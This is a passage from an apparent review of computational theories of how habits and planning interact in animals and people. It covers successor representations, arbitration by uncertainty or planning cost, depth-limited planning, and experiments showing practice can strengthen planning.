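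The theory also predicts that place fields bend around barriers and cluster near rewards. Mehrotra and Dubé cite observations of both. When Alvernhe and others blocked part of a maze and forced rats to take a detour, the fields near the barrier changed more than those further away. In a ring-shaped water maze, Hollup and others found the most place fields in the section with the hidden platform and the second most in the section just before it.

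These findings differ in how strongly they support *M*. Fields that bend around a barrier could also come from place cells that respond to walking distance. Walking distance cannot explain the backward skew, because the distance between two places does not depend on which way the rat usually runs. The ring-maze result is mixed. *M* predicts larger fields near the platform, where the rats spend more time, but Hollup and others found fields of about the same size everywhere.

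Evidence from people suggests that such predictions are not limited to space. Mehrotra and Dubé describe an analysis of brain scans from a virtual navigation task. Activity towards one end of the hippocampus reflected places further ahead than activity towards the other end, and activity in the prefrontal cortex reflected places further ahead still. In an experiment by Schapiro and others, people watched sequences of abstract images, and images with similar successors produced similar patterns of activity in the hippocampus.

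But predictive activity does not show that the brain multiplies *M* by reward to make choices. Place fields might skew simply because cells that fire in sequence strengthen their connections. Mehrotra and Dubé describe this as a way the brain could learn *M*, but the same activity could give a planner information about the next few places or help an animal recall individual journeys. A stronger test would change an animal's usual route while keeping the layout and reward the same. Place fields should then change gradually as the animal adopts the new route, and the change should predict which later revaluations the animal gets wrong.

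### Habits that pass a devaluation test

As explained earlier, an animal that relies on *M* can pass a devaluation test without planning, and it meets both conditions for goal-directed action. But its belief about the outcome, which *M* carries over from the animal's old routes, may be habitual.

Momennejad and colleagues call behaviour based on *M* a "subtler, more cognitive notion of habit". Contingency degradation does not reveal this kind of habit either, because the animal experiences the new rule directly. To detect it, an experimenter needs a test such as transition revaluation. The devaluation experiments described earlier therefore show that the rats knew what pressing produced, but they do not show whether the rats planned.

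This possibility has attracted attention in addiction research, where people often pass devaluation tests even though they are theorised to act from habit. *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction* proposes that years of following the same route to a reward, such as going to a favourite pub after work, can reduce *M* to a single column. Each step is then represented only by how close it usually is to the drink. If the column has also become rigid, it does not change when the person starts trying to resist.

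In the model, the person reaches the reward in 10 states and estimates the value of each as

value = *w* × γ<sup>steps to the reward</sup>,

where *w* is the learned worth of the reward. As long as the person never resists, *w* equals the actual reward of 1, and reaching the goal produces no prediction error. When the person resists, they stay where they are for a while. This is worse than the rigid map predicts, so the model lowers *w*. Getting the drink then comes as a pleasant surprise and raises *w* again.

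This can continue indefinitely. With a discount factor of 0.97, a learning rate of 0.5 and a 75% chance of resisting at each step, the surprise settles at roughly 0.4 of the full reward every time the person gives in. In an ordinary model with a separate value for each state, the surprise at the goal is zero. The lasting surprise resembles the dopamine signal that some theories attribute to addictive drugs, but it could also arise with gambling or gaming. Because the map is rigid, punishment after the reward also fails to discourage the behaviour.

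Musial and colleagues found no support for this theory. Under the theory, a person with a rigid, reduced map should adjust better to a new reward at an old goal than to one at a place that had never been a goal. High-risk drinkers did not show this difference, even in the bar, and showed no more sign of using *M* in general than low-risk drinkers. By their own reports, 228 of the 260 high-risk drinkers met the criteria for alcohol use disorder, so the result is not limited to occasional heavy drinkers.

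It is still a weak test of the theory, because participants learned the virtual bars within a single session, while the theory concerns maps that become rigid over years of real drinking. Participants also never had to resist a drink, and in the model resistance produces the lasting surprise.

Unexpectedly, behaviour differed less between changed rewards and changed transitions in the bar than in the apartment, for both high-risk and low-risk drinkers. In the best-fitting model, the weight on *M* was 0.69 in the apartment and 0.63 in the bar, with cached values making up the rest. Participants had learned about equally well in both settings, so poor attention is an unlikely explanation. Musial and colleagues suggest that experienced drinkers may have learned not to trust their maps in places where they are usually drunk, but nobody has tested this.

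## Why control passes from planning to habit

Many of the results so far suggest that people and animals combine planning with stored values or stored predictions. If so, some process, called arbitration, must determine how much each method influences a choice. Theories of arbitration try to explain why long training often turns a goal-directed action into a habit, and a good theory should also explain why it sometimes does not.

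An older account explains the change by the relative strength of two associations. According to *Hierarchical Action Control*, a rat at first presses the lever because of the response-outcome association, but practice strengthens the association between situation and response until it has more influence. This fits what Adams found, but it doesn't explain why an animal that can plan would come to rely on a less flexible system. Later theories mostly explain this by the errors that planning introduces or the time it takes.

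### Uncertainty

Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, argued that an animal should act on whichever estimate is more accurate. In their theory, a planner and a cached-value system learn from the same experience. For each action, both produce a mean estimate of its value and a variance, which measures how uncertain the estimate is. The animal then uses

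the planner's mean if Var(planner) < Var(cached value), and the cached mean otherwise,

and tends to choose the action with the higher value.

Uncertainty here means ignorance of the true value, not randomness in the reward. If a lever delivers a reward half the time and the rat knows this precisely, the rat is not uncertain about the lever's value.

The planner makes better use of limited experience, because a reward changes cached values only one step back at a time. But planning also introduces errors, because a real planner has to leave out some branches of the search. Daw and colleagues represented these errors as noise that builds up with every step. Both systems' estimates always remain somewhat uncertain, because both give less weight to old experience in case the task has changed.

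An invented example shows how these assumptions can produce a habit. Let *n* be the number of past trials that still count. The planner's variance is 1/*n*, plus 0.01 if the action is one step further from the food. The cached value's variance is 3/*n*. Only the last 300 trials count, and a rat with two levers divides them equally between the levers.

| Action | *n* | Planner's variance | Cached value's variance | In control |
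|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lever press, early | 30 | 0.043 | 0.100 | Planner |
| Lever press, late | 300 | 0.013 | 0.010 | Cached value |
| Visit to the food tray, late | 300 | 0.003 | 0.010 | Planner |
| Press on one of two levers, late | 150 | 0.017 | 0.020 | Planner |

Daw and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with a full version of the theory. The pattern matches the effect of overtraining on a single lever and the finding that control stays goal-directed when two actions earn different foods. The evidence on tray visits is weaker. In the experiment Daw and colleagues cite, overtrained rats made fewer visits after devaluation, but the effect was significant only when the analysis pooled several groups of rats, some with brain damage.

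Daw and colleagues also use the theory to explain incentive learning in a new way. They suggest that tasting a devalued food again returns control to the planner by reducing the uncertainty of its value estimates, rather than by updating the food's value. If they are right, a rat whose cached-value system no longer works should respond to the devaluation without having to taste the food again.

The theory accounts less well for the effects of predictability. Thrailkill and colleagues, and also Turner and Balleine, found that a tone that brings food only half the time discourages habits. One might expect the reverse, because Daw and colleagues point out that cached values have a relative advantage when a state can lead at random to several others, and such a tone is a simple case. The simulations also consisted of separate trials, so they do not explain why ratio and interval schedules differ.

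A cruder measure of reliability does better with the unreliable tones. In *A Novel Model for Arbitration Between Planning and Habitual Control Systems*, Sheikhnezhad Fard and Trappenberg (2019) simulated a two-jointed robot arm reaching for a target. A habitual controller and a planner each proposed a movement. The arm followed the habitual controller for the first two steps of each attempt. After that, it followed the habitual controller if the last reward prediction error was smaller than 1, and the planner otherwise. Once the arm had learned the task, it came to rely on habits.

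Prediction errors can come from ignorance or from randomness, and the errors alone do not show which. A tone that brings food half the time keeps surprising the rat however well it knows the odds, as in Bouton's theory of attention, so a strict enough threshold on prediction error would keep the planner in control. However, Sheikhnezhad Fard and Trappenberg were designing a controller and did not try to reproduce devaluation experiments.

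### The cost of delay

In Daw and colleagues' theory, the planner keeps running even when the cached value determines the choice. Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011) object in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* that practice would then not make responses faster. But Tolman's rats hesitated less at junctions as they learned a maze.

Keramati and colleagues assume instead that planning gives accurate values but takes time. The animal stores a mean and a variance for each cached value, and keeps track of how much reward it has recently been getting. It uses the cached values to estimate how much its choice would improve, on average, if it knew an action's true value. This is the value of perfect information, or VPI. The animal plans only if

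VPI(*s*, *a*) > *R̄* × τ,

where *R̄* is its average reward per second and τ is the number of seconds that planning takes. The right-hand side is the reward it could expect to earn in that time. If the inequality does not hold, the animal uses the cached mean. It makes this comparison separately for each action.

Knowing an action's true value is useful only if it changes the choice. The favourite may turn out to be worse than the second-best action, or another action may turn out to be better than the favourite. With two actions and normally distributed estimates,

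VPI = σ[*f*(*d*) − *d* × *F*(*d*)], where *d* = difference between the cached means / σ.

Here σ is the standard deviation of the action's cached value, *f*(*d*) is the height of the standard normal curve at *d*, and *F*(*d*) is the area under the curve beyond *d*.

Suppose a rat earns 0.2 units of reward per second and needs half a second to plan, so that planning costs 0.1.

| Stage of training | Cached means | σ | VPI | Cost | Result |
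|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 8 and 5 | 3 | 0.25 | 0.1 | Plan |
| Late | 8 and 5 | 1 | 0.0004 | 0.1 | Use cached values |
| Late, equally good actions | 8 and 8 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.1 | Plan |

As training reduces σ, the rat becomes almost sure that the first action is better and stops planning, even though it does not know either action's value exactly. If the actions are equally good, the rat remains unsure which is better, so planning remains worthwhile.

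Keramati and colleagues simulated an agent that earned a reward of 1 by pressing a lever and then visiting the food tray. Devaluation changed the reward to −1. When devaluation came after 40 training trials, the agent was still planning, and its probability of choosing the lever fell immediately but modestly, from at most about 60% to 50%, the same as for the alternative. When devaluation came after 240 trials, the agent had already stopped planning, at roughly trial 100, so its choices did not change at first.

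The habit did not last through the extinction test. Pressing earned nothing, so *R̄* fell towards zero, and the cached values of the two actions moved closer together. Planning became worthwhile again, so the agent adjusted to the devaluation. An overtrained rat should therefore look habitual at the start of a test, then hesitate more and become goal-directed. Experimenters could check this by reporting responses minute by minute, as Watson and colleagues recommend for other reasons.

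The theory explains why Kosaki and Dickinson's rats remained goal-directed when two levers earned different foods of similar value. It may also explain Turner and Balleine's results. During a reliable signal, one lever was clearly better than the other, so VPI would be low. When the signal was unreliable, the correct lever earned less, which would narrow the difference between the levers and reduce the reward lost by taking time to plan.

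The higher the rate of reward, the more reward a rat forgoes while planning. If the rat in the table earned 0.6 units per second, it would forgo 0.3 units by planning, so it would use cached values even early in training. This prediction fits Hu and colleagues' first experiment, in which only the rats on the rich schedule lost their sensitivity to devaluation. It does not fit the 2020 experiment by Garr and others, in which moderate training made rats goal-directed only on the richer schedule, unless the other rats had not yet learned what pressing produced.

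Different theories make different predictions about rats that can choose between two levers at any moment. Keramati and colleagues compare their theory with the uncertainty theory and with Dickinson's correlation theory:

| After long training | Correlation | Uncertainty | Cost of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One lever | Habit | Habit | Habit |
| Two levers, same food | Habit | Either | Goal-directed |
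| Two levers, different foods of equal value | Goal-directed | Goal-directed | Goal-directed |
| Two levers, foods of very different value | Habit | Goal-directed | Habit |

When Keramati and colleagues wrote their paper, nobody had tested the second and fourth cases with both levers available together. Holland had trained rats on two actions for the same food, but in separate sessions, so the rats never had to compare them.

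They also propose an experiment in which only the planner becomes less certain. A rat first receives moderate training in a T-shaped maze, where food is always at the end of one arm. The experimenter then puts the rat directly in that arm a few times, with food arriving at random or not at all. Finally, the rat enters the maze from the opposite side. If the planner's uncertainty matters, the rat may now repeat its old turn and end up in the wrong arm. Under the cost theory, it should still go to where the food was, because its cached values at the junction have not changed.

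Response times give the cost theory some support. In one experiment, the correct response to each of two symbols changed without warning. People responded more slowly while working out the new rule than once they were applying it, although the movement itself took the same time throughout. Experiments have also found, as the theory predicts, that having more options slows people's choices at first but not after long practice. However, the theory predicts that each extra option adds the same delay, whereas the observed delay grows with the logarithm of the number of options.

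The main weakness of Keramati and colleagues' theory is that the decision to plan does not depend on what the planner knows. A new animal's cached values are very uncertain, so the value of perfect information (VPI) is high and favours planning, even though the planner has not learned anything useful yet. Spoken or written instructions cause a similar problem. In several of the experiments on people, participants learned from a message that one outcome had lost its value, and they responded less for it even after three days of training. On this theory, the message would not make them start planning, because it would not change their cached values. Keramati and colleagues acknowledge that their theory does not cover such cases.

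### Planning a few steps ahead

Both theories make an animal choose between planning and a cached value for each action. It could instead search a few steps ahead and use cached values for everything after that, as described earlier. Keramati, Smittenaar and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal–directed spectrum*, call this "plan-until-habit". For a planning depth of *k* steps,

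*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *r*<sub>0</sub> + γ*r*<sub>1</sub> + … + γ<sup>*k*−1</sup>*r*<sub>*k*−1</sub> + γ<sup>*k*</sup>*Q*<sub>cached</sub>(*s*′, *a*′),

where *s*′ is the state that the agent expects after *k* steps. With *k* at zero, the agent relies entirely on cached values, and as *k* increases it becomes a full planner. Habit is then a matter of degree.

To find out whether people do this, Keramati and colleagues added a third stage to the two-step task, a choice task with uncertain transitions that researchers use to estimate how much people rely on planning and on cached values. Each choice in the first two stages led to one place 70% of the time and to another 30%. One of four final places contained a reward, which stayed there for about five trials on average before moving.

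A person's choices after a reward show how far ahead they plan. Someone who plans every step tries to get back to the same final place. Someone who plans one step and then uses cached values tries to get back to the same second-stage place, whatever happened afterwards. Someone who uses only cached values repeats the first choice.

| Transitions on the rewarded trial | Full planning | One step, then cached values | Cached values only |
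|---|---|---|---|
| Common, common | Repeat | Repeat | Repeat |
| Common, rare | Switch | Repeat | Repeat |
| Rare, common | Switch | Switch | Repeat |
| Rare, rare | Repeat | Switch | Repeat |

Fifteen people had 2 seconds for each choice and another 15 had 0.7 seconds, and each person completed about 400 trials. Those with more time used more full planning, both after rewarded trials (*p* = 0.011) and after unrewarded ones (*p* = 0.027). Those with less time relied more on planning one step and then using cached values, although this difference was clear only after rewarded trials (*p* = 0.034, compared with 0.9 after unrewarded ones). In both groups, the best-fitting model of the first choice combined these two strategies and did not include choosing from cached values alone.

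The experiment is fairly good evidence that people can plan to an intermediate depth and that hurrying them makes their planning shallower. But it varied how much time people had to plan, not how much training they had, so it does not show that practice has the same effect. The reward also kept moving, which gave people a good reason to go on planning.

Sezener, Dezfouli and Keramati (2019), in *Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values*, explain how training could reduce depth. Their agent builds its search one step at a time. It estimates how much its choice would improve if it extended each route by one more step, and extends the most promising route if

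expected improvement > *R̄* × ε,

where ε is the time one step takes. Otherwise it stops searching and chooses.

Looking further ahead helps because the agent uses an uncertain cached value later, when the discount factor shrinks its contribution more. A cached value with variance σ² adds γ<sup>2*d*</sup>σ² to the uncertainty of a route searched to depth *d*. With γ at 0.9, this is 66% of σ² after two steps and 53% after three.

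As training makes the cached values more precise, each step of search removes less uncertainty. Suppose two routes continue to look equally good, γ is 0.9 and each step of search carries a penalty of 0.05. An animal following the rule would extend a route for 12 steps when σ is 1, for 6 steps when σ is 0.5, and not at all when σ is 0.25. Planning therefore fades gradually, and an animal partway through training could be sensitive to devaluation when the food is close but not when it is far away.

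Experience also changes where the agent searches. In a simulated 7 × 7 grid, an agent without experience searched almost evenly in all directions. After sampling ten random journeys from each location, it searched mainly towards the goal. Practice might therefore make planning more selective as well as shallower. This could matter for experts who plan further ahead than beginners.

The rule also reproduces people's tendency to stop considering a sequence of moves that begins with a large loss. After such a loss, further search is unlikely to show that the sequence is the best one. But Sezener and colleagues assume that the result of every action is certain, and they say that direct experiments are still needed to test whether people use anything like this rule.

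### A single system

If cached values already form part of every plan, habits may not require arbitration. In *A single reinforcement learning model to unify habit formation and Pavlovian-instrumental interaction*, Okitsu and Sakai (2026) tested this in a simulated conditioning chamber. Their agent looked ahead just far enough to predict pressing the lever, going to the food tray and eating, then added a learned value for the state it expected to be in afterwards. The depth of search never changed, and no separate process adjusted the balance between search and learned values.

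The agent trained for between 1 and 40 half-hour sessions on an interval schedule averaging 30 seconds. Okitsu and Sakai then changed the value of the food from 1 to −1 and measured pressing for five minutes. Devaluation had less effect after more training sessions. The same pattern appeared when they switched off learning during the test, so new learning cannot explain it.

Okitsu and Sakai attribute the change to the agent learning the outcomes of its actions faster than the values of states. It needed only a few sessions to learn what each action led to, so its early pressing came mainly from search. The state values, which reflect reward over a longer period, took many more sessions to develop, even though Okitsu and Sakai gave them the higher of the two learning rates. These values gradually contributed more to each choice, and devaluation did not immediately change them.

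This shows that a decline in sensitivity with training does not prove that control has passed from one system to another. It is weaker evidence about how animals work, because Okitsu and Sakai chose the learning rates to make changes visible within the planned number of sessions, tuned the costs of moving to produce realistic response rates, and ran each condition only ten times. They also did not simulate brain damage. Daw and colleagues had argued that theories which blend the two kinds of control cannot easily explain why damage to one region removes goal-directed control while damage to another removes habits. A single system might explain this if different regions handled the search and the state values, but this needs testing.

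### Compression

Planning may also be demanding because complicated behaviour takes more information to specify. An efficient code for sending messages gives shorter codes to more common messages. Behaviour could follow the same principle, with a simple default for common situations and extra computation for exceptions.

Piray and Daw's model, described earlier, includes a penalty for departing from a default policy. Suppose the default also adapts to whatever the agent usually does, and λ, which sets the size of the penalty, is 1. If a rat has turned left on 95% of its visits to a junction, the penalty is 0.05 units of reward for always turning left and 3.0 for always turning right. Turning right is then worthwhile only if it yields roughly 2.9 more units of reward than turning left. If the rat has turned each way equally often, the two penalties are equal.

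On this account, habits develop for frequent actions, and planning continues for exceptions that matter enough to justify the effort. This could explain why alternating between actions keeps control goal-directed, if the situations share a default. If each situation has its own default, a rat that always presses the same lever after the same signal could still form a habit, as Turner and Balleine's rats did. The account does not explain why unreliable signals prevented habits, because the rats still usually pressed the same lever.

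Habits may save more than mental effort. *Habit formation viewed as structural change in the behavioral network* suggests that forming habits can be seen as a way of saving energy. *Synergizing habits and goals with variational Bayes* studies the transition with a statistical method that also balances performance against departure from a prior expectation. It describes the automatic shift to habit with repeated training as well known but not yet fully understood.

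### Repetition regardless of reward

In theories based on uncertainty and delay, a habit depends on a stored estimate of reward. Some researchers disagree and return to Thorndike's law of exercise, which holds that repetition itself strengthens an action.

In a simple version, each action has a habit strength *H* between 0 and 1. When the animal performs action *a*,

*H*(*a*) ← *H*(*a*) + α[1 − *H*(*a*)],

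and the strength of every other action falls by a fraction α. With α at 0.05, an action that starts at zero has a strength of 0.40 after 10 repetitions and 0.95 after 60. Reward does not appear in the rule, and matters only because it leads the goal-directed system to choose the same action repeatedly. The action prediction error that Greenstreet and colleagues found in mice could provide the necessary learning signal.

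In an extinction test, devaluing the outcome lowers neither a cached value nor a habit strength of this kind. When the action starts producing the unwanted outcome again, the cached value falls directly, but habit strength falls only when the animal does something else in the same situation. Another system therefore has to interrupt the old action first.

In *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*, people were more likely to choose what they had often chosen before, whatever it had earned, although reward had a larger effect. *Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task* cites questionnaire studies in which people reliably repeat everyday behaviour in the same context, such as their morning routine or their way of getting to work. Such studies cannot easily rule out that people repeat these actions because the actions work well. *Context-dependent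 interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure* used computer modelling to separate the effect of repetition from that of how well an action works, and found that habit strength depended on the number of past repetitions.

A bias towards repetition is not the same as insensitivity to devaluation, and repetition alone cannot explain the animal results. Thrailkill and colleagues' rats pressed for 66 sessions without forming a habit. Ratio schedules generally produce faster pressing than interval schedules, so if repetition were enough, they should also produce habits sooner, but habits usually form sooner on interval schedules. A repetition theory therefore needs a further rule for when the habit controls behaviour. For example, the goal-directed system might keep more influence when the animal experiences a strong relationship between its actions and rewards. This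 would bring the theory closer to Dickinson's.

### Action sequences

Another explanation is that practice joins separate actions into a sequence, which then runs as a unit. *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control* gives the example of making tea. Someone who has done it often chooses only to make tea. Putting the teabag in the pot then leads to adding hot water, and that leads to pouring, without a separate choice at each step.

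In this theory, the goal-directed system still chooses the sequence, so planning and habit work together. The individual steps become habitual because the person no longer considers the consequences of each one. Combining actions into a sequence also leaves fewer decisions to make. Choosing between two actions at each of three steps gives eight possible plans, but someone who has combined one set of three actions into a unit can treat it as a single option.

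*Actions, Action Sequences and Habits* (Dezfouli and Balleine, 2013) tested this idea with a two-stage choice task. If planning and cached values compete separately at each stage, a habitual first choice need not lead to a habitual second one, but if the two choices form a sequence, a habitual first action should trigger the second. For example, someone who has combined "left, then right" into a sequence might press right even when the first choice unexpectedly leads to a place where left is better. Dezfouli and Balleine present their results as evidence for sequences under goal-directed control.

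The theory can explain why practised behaviour becomes fast and fluent. It also fits Halbout and colleagues' finding that devaluation reduced rats' isolated lever presses but not presses followed by a check of the food tray. The press and the check may have become a unit that the rats no longer evaluated step by step.

But if a goal-directed system chooses the whole sequence, devaluing its outcome should still make the animal choose it less. Explaining why overtrained rats keep starting the sequence requires an addition to the theory, such as a cue that triggers the sequence directly or a stored value for the sequence that devaluation does not immediately change. Balleine and Dezfouli have proposed that cues both trigger the movement and activate a representation of the action, which retrieves the outcome and its current value. Behaviour then depends on both how strongly the movement is triggered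 and how the outcome is valued. It is not clear how this would make behaviour completely insensitive to devaluation unless the triggering overwhelmed the evaluation.

### When habits should form

Although these theories define habits differently, they similarly predict that habits should become stronger if an animal keeps facing the same problem and the same action keeps working best. The animal's estimates become more precise, and it repeats one action or sequence often enough for that behaviour to become the default.

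If the best action keeps changing, planning should continue for longer. Old experience becomes less useful, which reduces the accuracy of cached values more than that of planning, because cached values need more experience to become accurate. The expected gain from planning also stays high, and the animal does not repeat any one action consistently. The results of Keramati and colleagues' three-stage task are consistent with this. The reward moved every few trials, and even people under time pressure did not rely on cached values alone for their first choice.

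A reward that arrives at random is a different case because the best action may stay the same. Under the uncertainty theory, an animal could form a habit once it knows the odds, and repetition could also produce one. A system that monitors prediction errors would keep planning. Thrailkill and colleagues' results favour the prediction-error account, at least in rats.

A direct test would be to train two groups of animals for the same length of time and with the same number of rewards. One group would always earn food from the same action, while the other would have to switch actions every few sessions. Most of these theories predict a stronger habit in the first group. If both groups had performed the tested action equally often, this difference would suggest that habits depend on more than the number of repetitions.

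## When practice strengthens planning

Most theories of arbitration predict that planning will continue if the best action keeps changing. Some experiments suggest that practice can also improve planning, so that people can plan while doing something else or plan more steps ahead.

### The two-step task

The two-step task separates planning from cached values by sometimes taking people to an unexpected place. Economides, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2015) used a common version in *Model-Based Reasoning in Humans Becomes Automatic with Training*. People chose between two abstract images, A and B. Image A led to one pair of new images (pair 1) on 70% of trials and to another (pair 2) on the other 30%. Image B did the reverse. People then chose one image from the pair they had reached, and that choice either earned a coin or did not. The chance of a coin for each of these four images drifted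 between about 25% and 75%, so people had to keep learning.

Trials with a rare transition are the most informative, as in the three-stage version described earlier. If someone chooses A, unexpectedly reaches pair 2 and earns a coin, cached values favour choosing A again, but a planner will tend to switch to B, which usually leads to pair 2.

Researchers estimate the mixture of the two by fitting a weight *w* to each person's choices:

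value = *w* × planned value + (1 − *w*) × cached value.

If the best image in pair 1 is worth 0.4 and the best in pair 2 is worth 0.6, the planned value of A is 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.46, and that of B is 0.54. Suppose the cached values are 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. A then has the higher combined value when *w* is 0.5 (0.53 against 0.47), but B has the higher value when *w* is 0.8 (0.51 against 0.49).

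One criticism of the task is that planning barely increases reward. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, simulated agents with the best possible settings. The planner earned a reward on 55.7% of trials and an agent with cached values on 55.8%, compared with 50% for choosing at random. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* also found in simulations that planning brought no advantage. A low *w* may therefore mean that a person could have planned but saw no reason to.

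The task can also fail to detect any planning. *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions* found no evidence of planning in a two-step task, in either patients with ventromedial prefrontal damage or the comparison groups. All the groups chose better than chance, so they understood something about the rewards.

### Planning with a distracting second task

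Distraction normally reduces *w*, which suggests that planning needs attention or working memory. Economides and colleagues tested whether this still held after practice. On some trials, two digits of different sizes appeared briefly above images A and B. At the end of the trial, people saw the word "SIZE" or "VALUE" and had to report which side had shown the physically larger digit or the numerically larger one. They had to remember both answers while doing the two-step task.

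One group of 22 people practised for three days and did the number task on some trials every day. On day 1, their *w* was 0.12 lower with the number task than without it. By day 3, *w* had risen by 0.32 with the number task, but by only 0.11 without it.

Another 23 people practised only the two-step task for two days and first did the number task on day 3. Adding the number task did not significantly reduce their *w*. They were about as accurate at it (83%) as the other group had been on day 1 (82%), so better number skills cannot explain why they could plan while distracted. But Economides and colleagues report a separate test of distraction for each group, and finding a significant drop in only one group is weaker evidence than comparing the two drops directly.

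The rise of 0.32 is also hard to attribute to better planning alone. The averages imply that on day 3 the daily-distraction group's *w* was about 0.09 higher with the number task than without it, and distraction is unlikely to have improved their planning. Because *w* measures planning relative to cached values, it also rises if cached values lose influence. A second analysis found no significant influence of cached values on choices people made while distracted. Economides and colleagues excluded 20 of their 65 participants, 16 of them for poor accuracy on the number task, so the result applies to people who could manage both tasks.

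Practice may help planning less when people are not distracted. In *No substantial change in the balance between model-free and model-based control*, Grosskurth, Bach, Economides and colleagues (2019) trained 20 healthy people on the two-step task and found little change in that balance. In the earlier study, *w* also changed only modestly without distraction, so the two studies are compatible if practice mainly makes planning less demanding.

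Economides and colleagues suggest several explanations for their own result:

- The brain may carry out the calculation more efficiently, or in regions that the number task does not need.
- Recognising the images and remembering recent events may become easier, leaving more capacity for planning.
- People may calculate at the end of each trial, just after seeing the outcome, and store the answer as a cached value. At the next choice they would only have to look it up, much like an agent that uses replay.
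- People may have learned a shortcut, such as raising the value of the image they did not choose when a rare transition leads to a coin.

If people stored answers or used a shortcut, they were no longer planning at the moment of choice, even though they chose as a planner would. The data do not distinguish these explanations. Researchers could test for stored answers by announcing a change in the rewards just before a choice. People who had calculated the values in advance would have to recalculate them, so distraction should impair their choices even after long practice.

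### Deeper search in a board game

The two-step task lets people plan at most two choices ahead, so it cannot show whether practice extends planning further. *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, by van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, examined this using a game in which two players take turns placing pieces on a board of 4 by 9 squares, and the first to get four in a row wins. The game has about 1.2 × 10<sup>16</sup> possible unfinished positions.

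They could not observe planning directly, so they fitted a computer model to each player's moves. The model evaluates a position by counting certain patterns of pieces and giving each pattern a weight. It then searches possible continuations, extending the line of play that currently looks best for both sides and dropping moves that look poor. It also overlooks some patterns at random, as an inattentive player might. Planning depth is the length of the best line the model has found when it stops searching.

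Thirty people played against computer opponents in five sessions, with at most two days between sessions. Their average rating rose by 90 points on the Elo scale, which chess players also use. A player with a 90-point advantage should score about 63% against the weaker player. van Opheusden and colleagues estimated how much each part of the model contributed to this gain:

| Part of the model | Change with practice | Effect on rating |
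|---|---|---|
| Planning depth | About 0.26 moves deeper per session | +36 points |
| Attention | Fewer overlooked patterns | +46 points |
| Evaluation rule | Slightly less accurate | −6.6 points |

The three parts add up to about 75 points, so the model does not account for all of the improvement. Better attention contributed slightly more than deeper planning. Players moved faster in later sessions, so taking more time does not explain their deeper planning.

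The same changes appeared in 1,000 randomly chosen users of a mobile app, each of whom had played at least 100 games. Their planning depth rose and they overlooked fewer patterns. In this group, the evaluation rule also improved, possibly because it started out worse. Its estimates initially correlated at about 0.48 with the true value of positions, compared with 0.53 in the laboratory group.

Gobet and Waters (2023), in *Searching for answers*, relate the study to an old debate about chess expertise, which some researchers attribute to recognising patterns and others to searching further ahead. The laboratory results support the search explanation, although the app data suggest that beginners also learn to judge positions better.

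The conclusion about depth depends on the model. If experienced players noticed patterns missing from the model, they could find good moves without searching far, and the fitted model might overestimate their search depth. Van Opheusden and colleagues found that the fitting procedure could separate depth from the weights of the patterns the model includes, and that their main result held under alternative versions of the model, but they acknowledge that they cannot rule out patterns it omits. *Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning*, which uses neural networks to look for improvements to the model, also describes it as informative but open to refinement.

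Other evidence suggests that the model describes something real about how people play. After being fitted to some of a player's moves, it predicted about 41% of that player's other moves, and its search tended to visit the squares that players looked at. Observers who knew the game could tell its moves from human moves only 55% of the time. When players had 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move, the estimated depth increased with the time allowed, as it should if depth reflects how much they calculated. But they did not play better, and the model fits suggest that more frequent oversights cancelled out the benefit of deeper search.

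The absolute depth is less certain than the increase. The model fits best with a depth of four to six moves, which is more than players report. Its later moves are also vaguer than its early ones, so someone with a fitted depth of five may not have a definite plan for all five moves. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* proposes that people meeting a game for the first time use a shallower search than this. That is consistent with practice making search deeper, though the paper does not follow the same people as they learn.

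### Preparing finger movements further ahead

Practice can also extend how far ahead people prepare simple movements. In *The Planning Horizon for Movement Sequences*, Ariani, Kordjazi and colleagues (2021) asked people to press keys in response to a row of 14 digits, each standing for one finger. The number of digits people could see ahead varied between trials, from only the next one to the whole row. Fourteen people practised for five days, two hours a day. The researchers analysed only random sequences, so the participants could not have learned the order of the presses in advance.

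Seeing more digits helped people press faster, but the benefit levelled off after three or four. The researchers described this with the curve

time = *a* × e<sup>−*b*(*n* − 1)</sup> + *c*,

where *n* is the number of visible digits, *a* is the time a person could save by seeing further ahead, *b* is how quickly the benefit levels off, and *c* is the time that remains. They defined the planning horizon as the *n* at which a person had gained 99% of the possible benefit. It grew from 3.20 digits on day 1 to 3.88 on day 5 (*p* = 0.014), and increased in 12 of the 14 people.

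People also became faster when they could see only one digit, which shows that single responses improved. But they gained more when they could see two or three digits, so better single responses cannot explain the whole improvement. Eyesight is also an unlikely explanation, because people in a separate check could identify six digits to the right of where they were looking, and practice did not make participants in the main experiment look further ahead.

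Ariani and colleagues point out that a longer horizon is difficult to separate from better use of the digits within it. Planning here also means something simpler than in the two-step task. The digits showed people what to press, so they did not have to predict the results of different actions or compare their values. The experiment shows that practice can help people prepare several actions ahead, even when the sequence is new.

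### Rats that keep planning

Miller, Botvinick and Brody (2017), in *Dorsal hippocampus contributes to model-based planning*, found that rats still chose as planners would after extensive training on a two-step task. This suggests that long training does not always replace planning with habits.

*Value representations in the rodent orbitofrontal cortex drive learning, not choice* describes the task. A rat pokes its nose into one of two choice ports. One choice makes a left-hand water port available 80% of the time and a right-hand one 20% of the time, while the other choice does the reverse. A sound and a light show which water port is available, and the rat pokes its nose there. One water port gives water on 80% of visits and the other on 20%, and these probabilities swap at unpredictable times. So the rat has to keep working out which water port is better and pick the choice port that usually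 leads to it.

Miller and colleagues then silenced the dorsal hippocampus, the upper part of the hippocampus in rats, and planning declined. According to *The Importance of Common Currency Tasks in Translational Psychiatry*, they found little sign of cached values in the rats' choices, unlike in people's, and suggested that the rats' greater training might explain the difference. This would be the opposite of the usual effect of overtraining. But these results come from trained rats, so they are stronger evidence that planning-like choices can survive long practice than that practice increased them.

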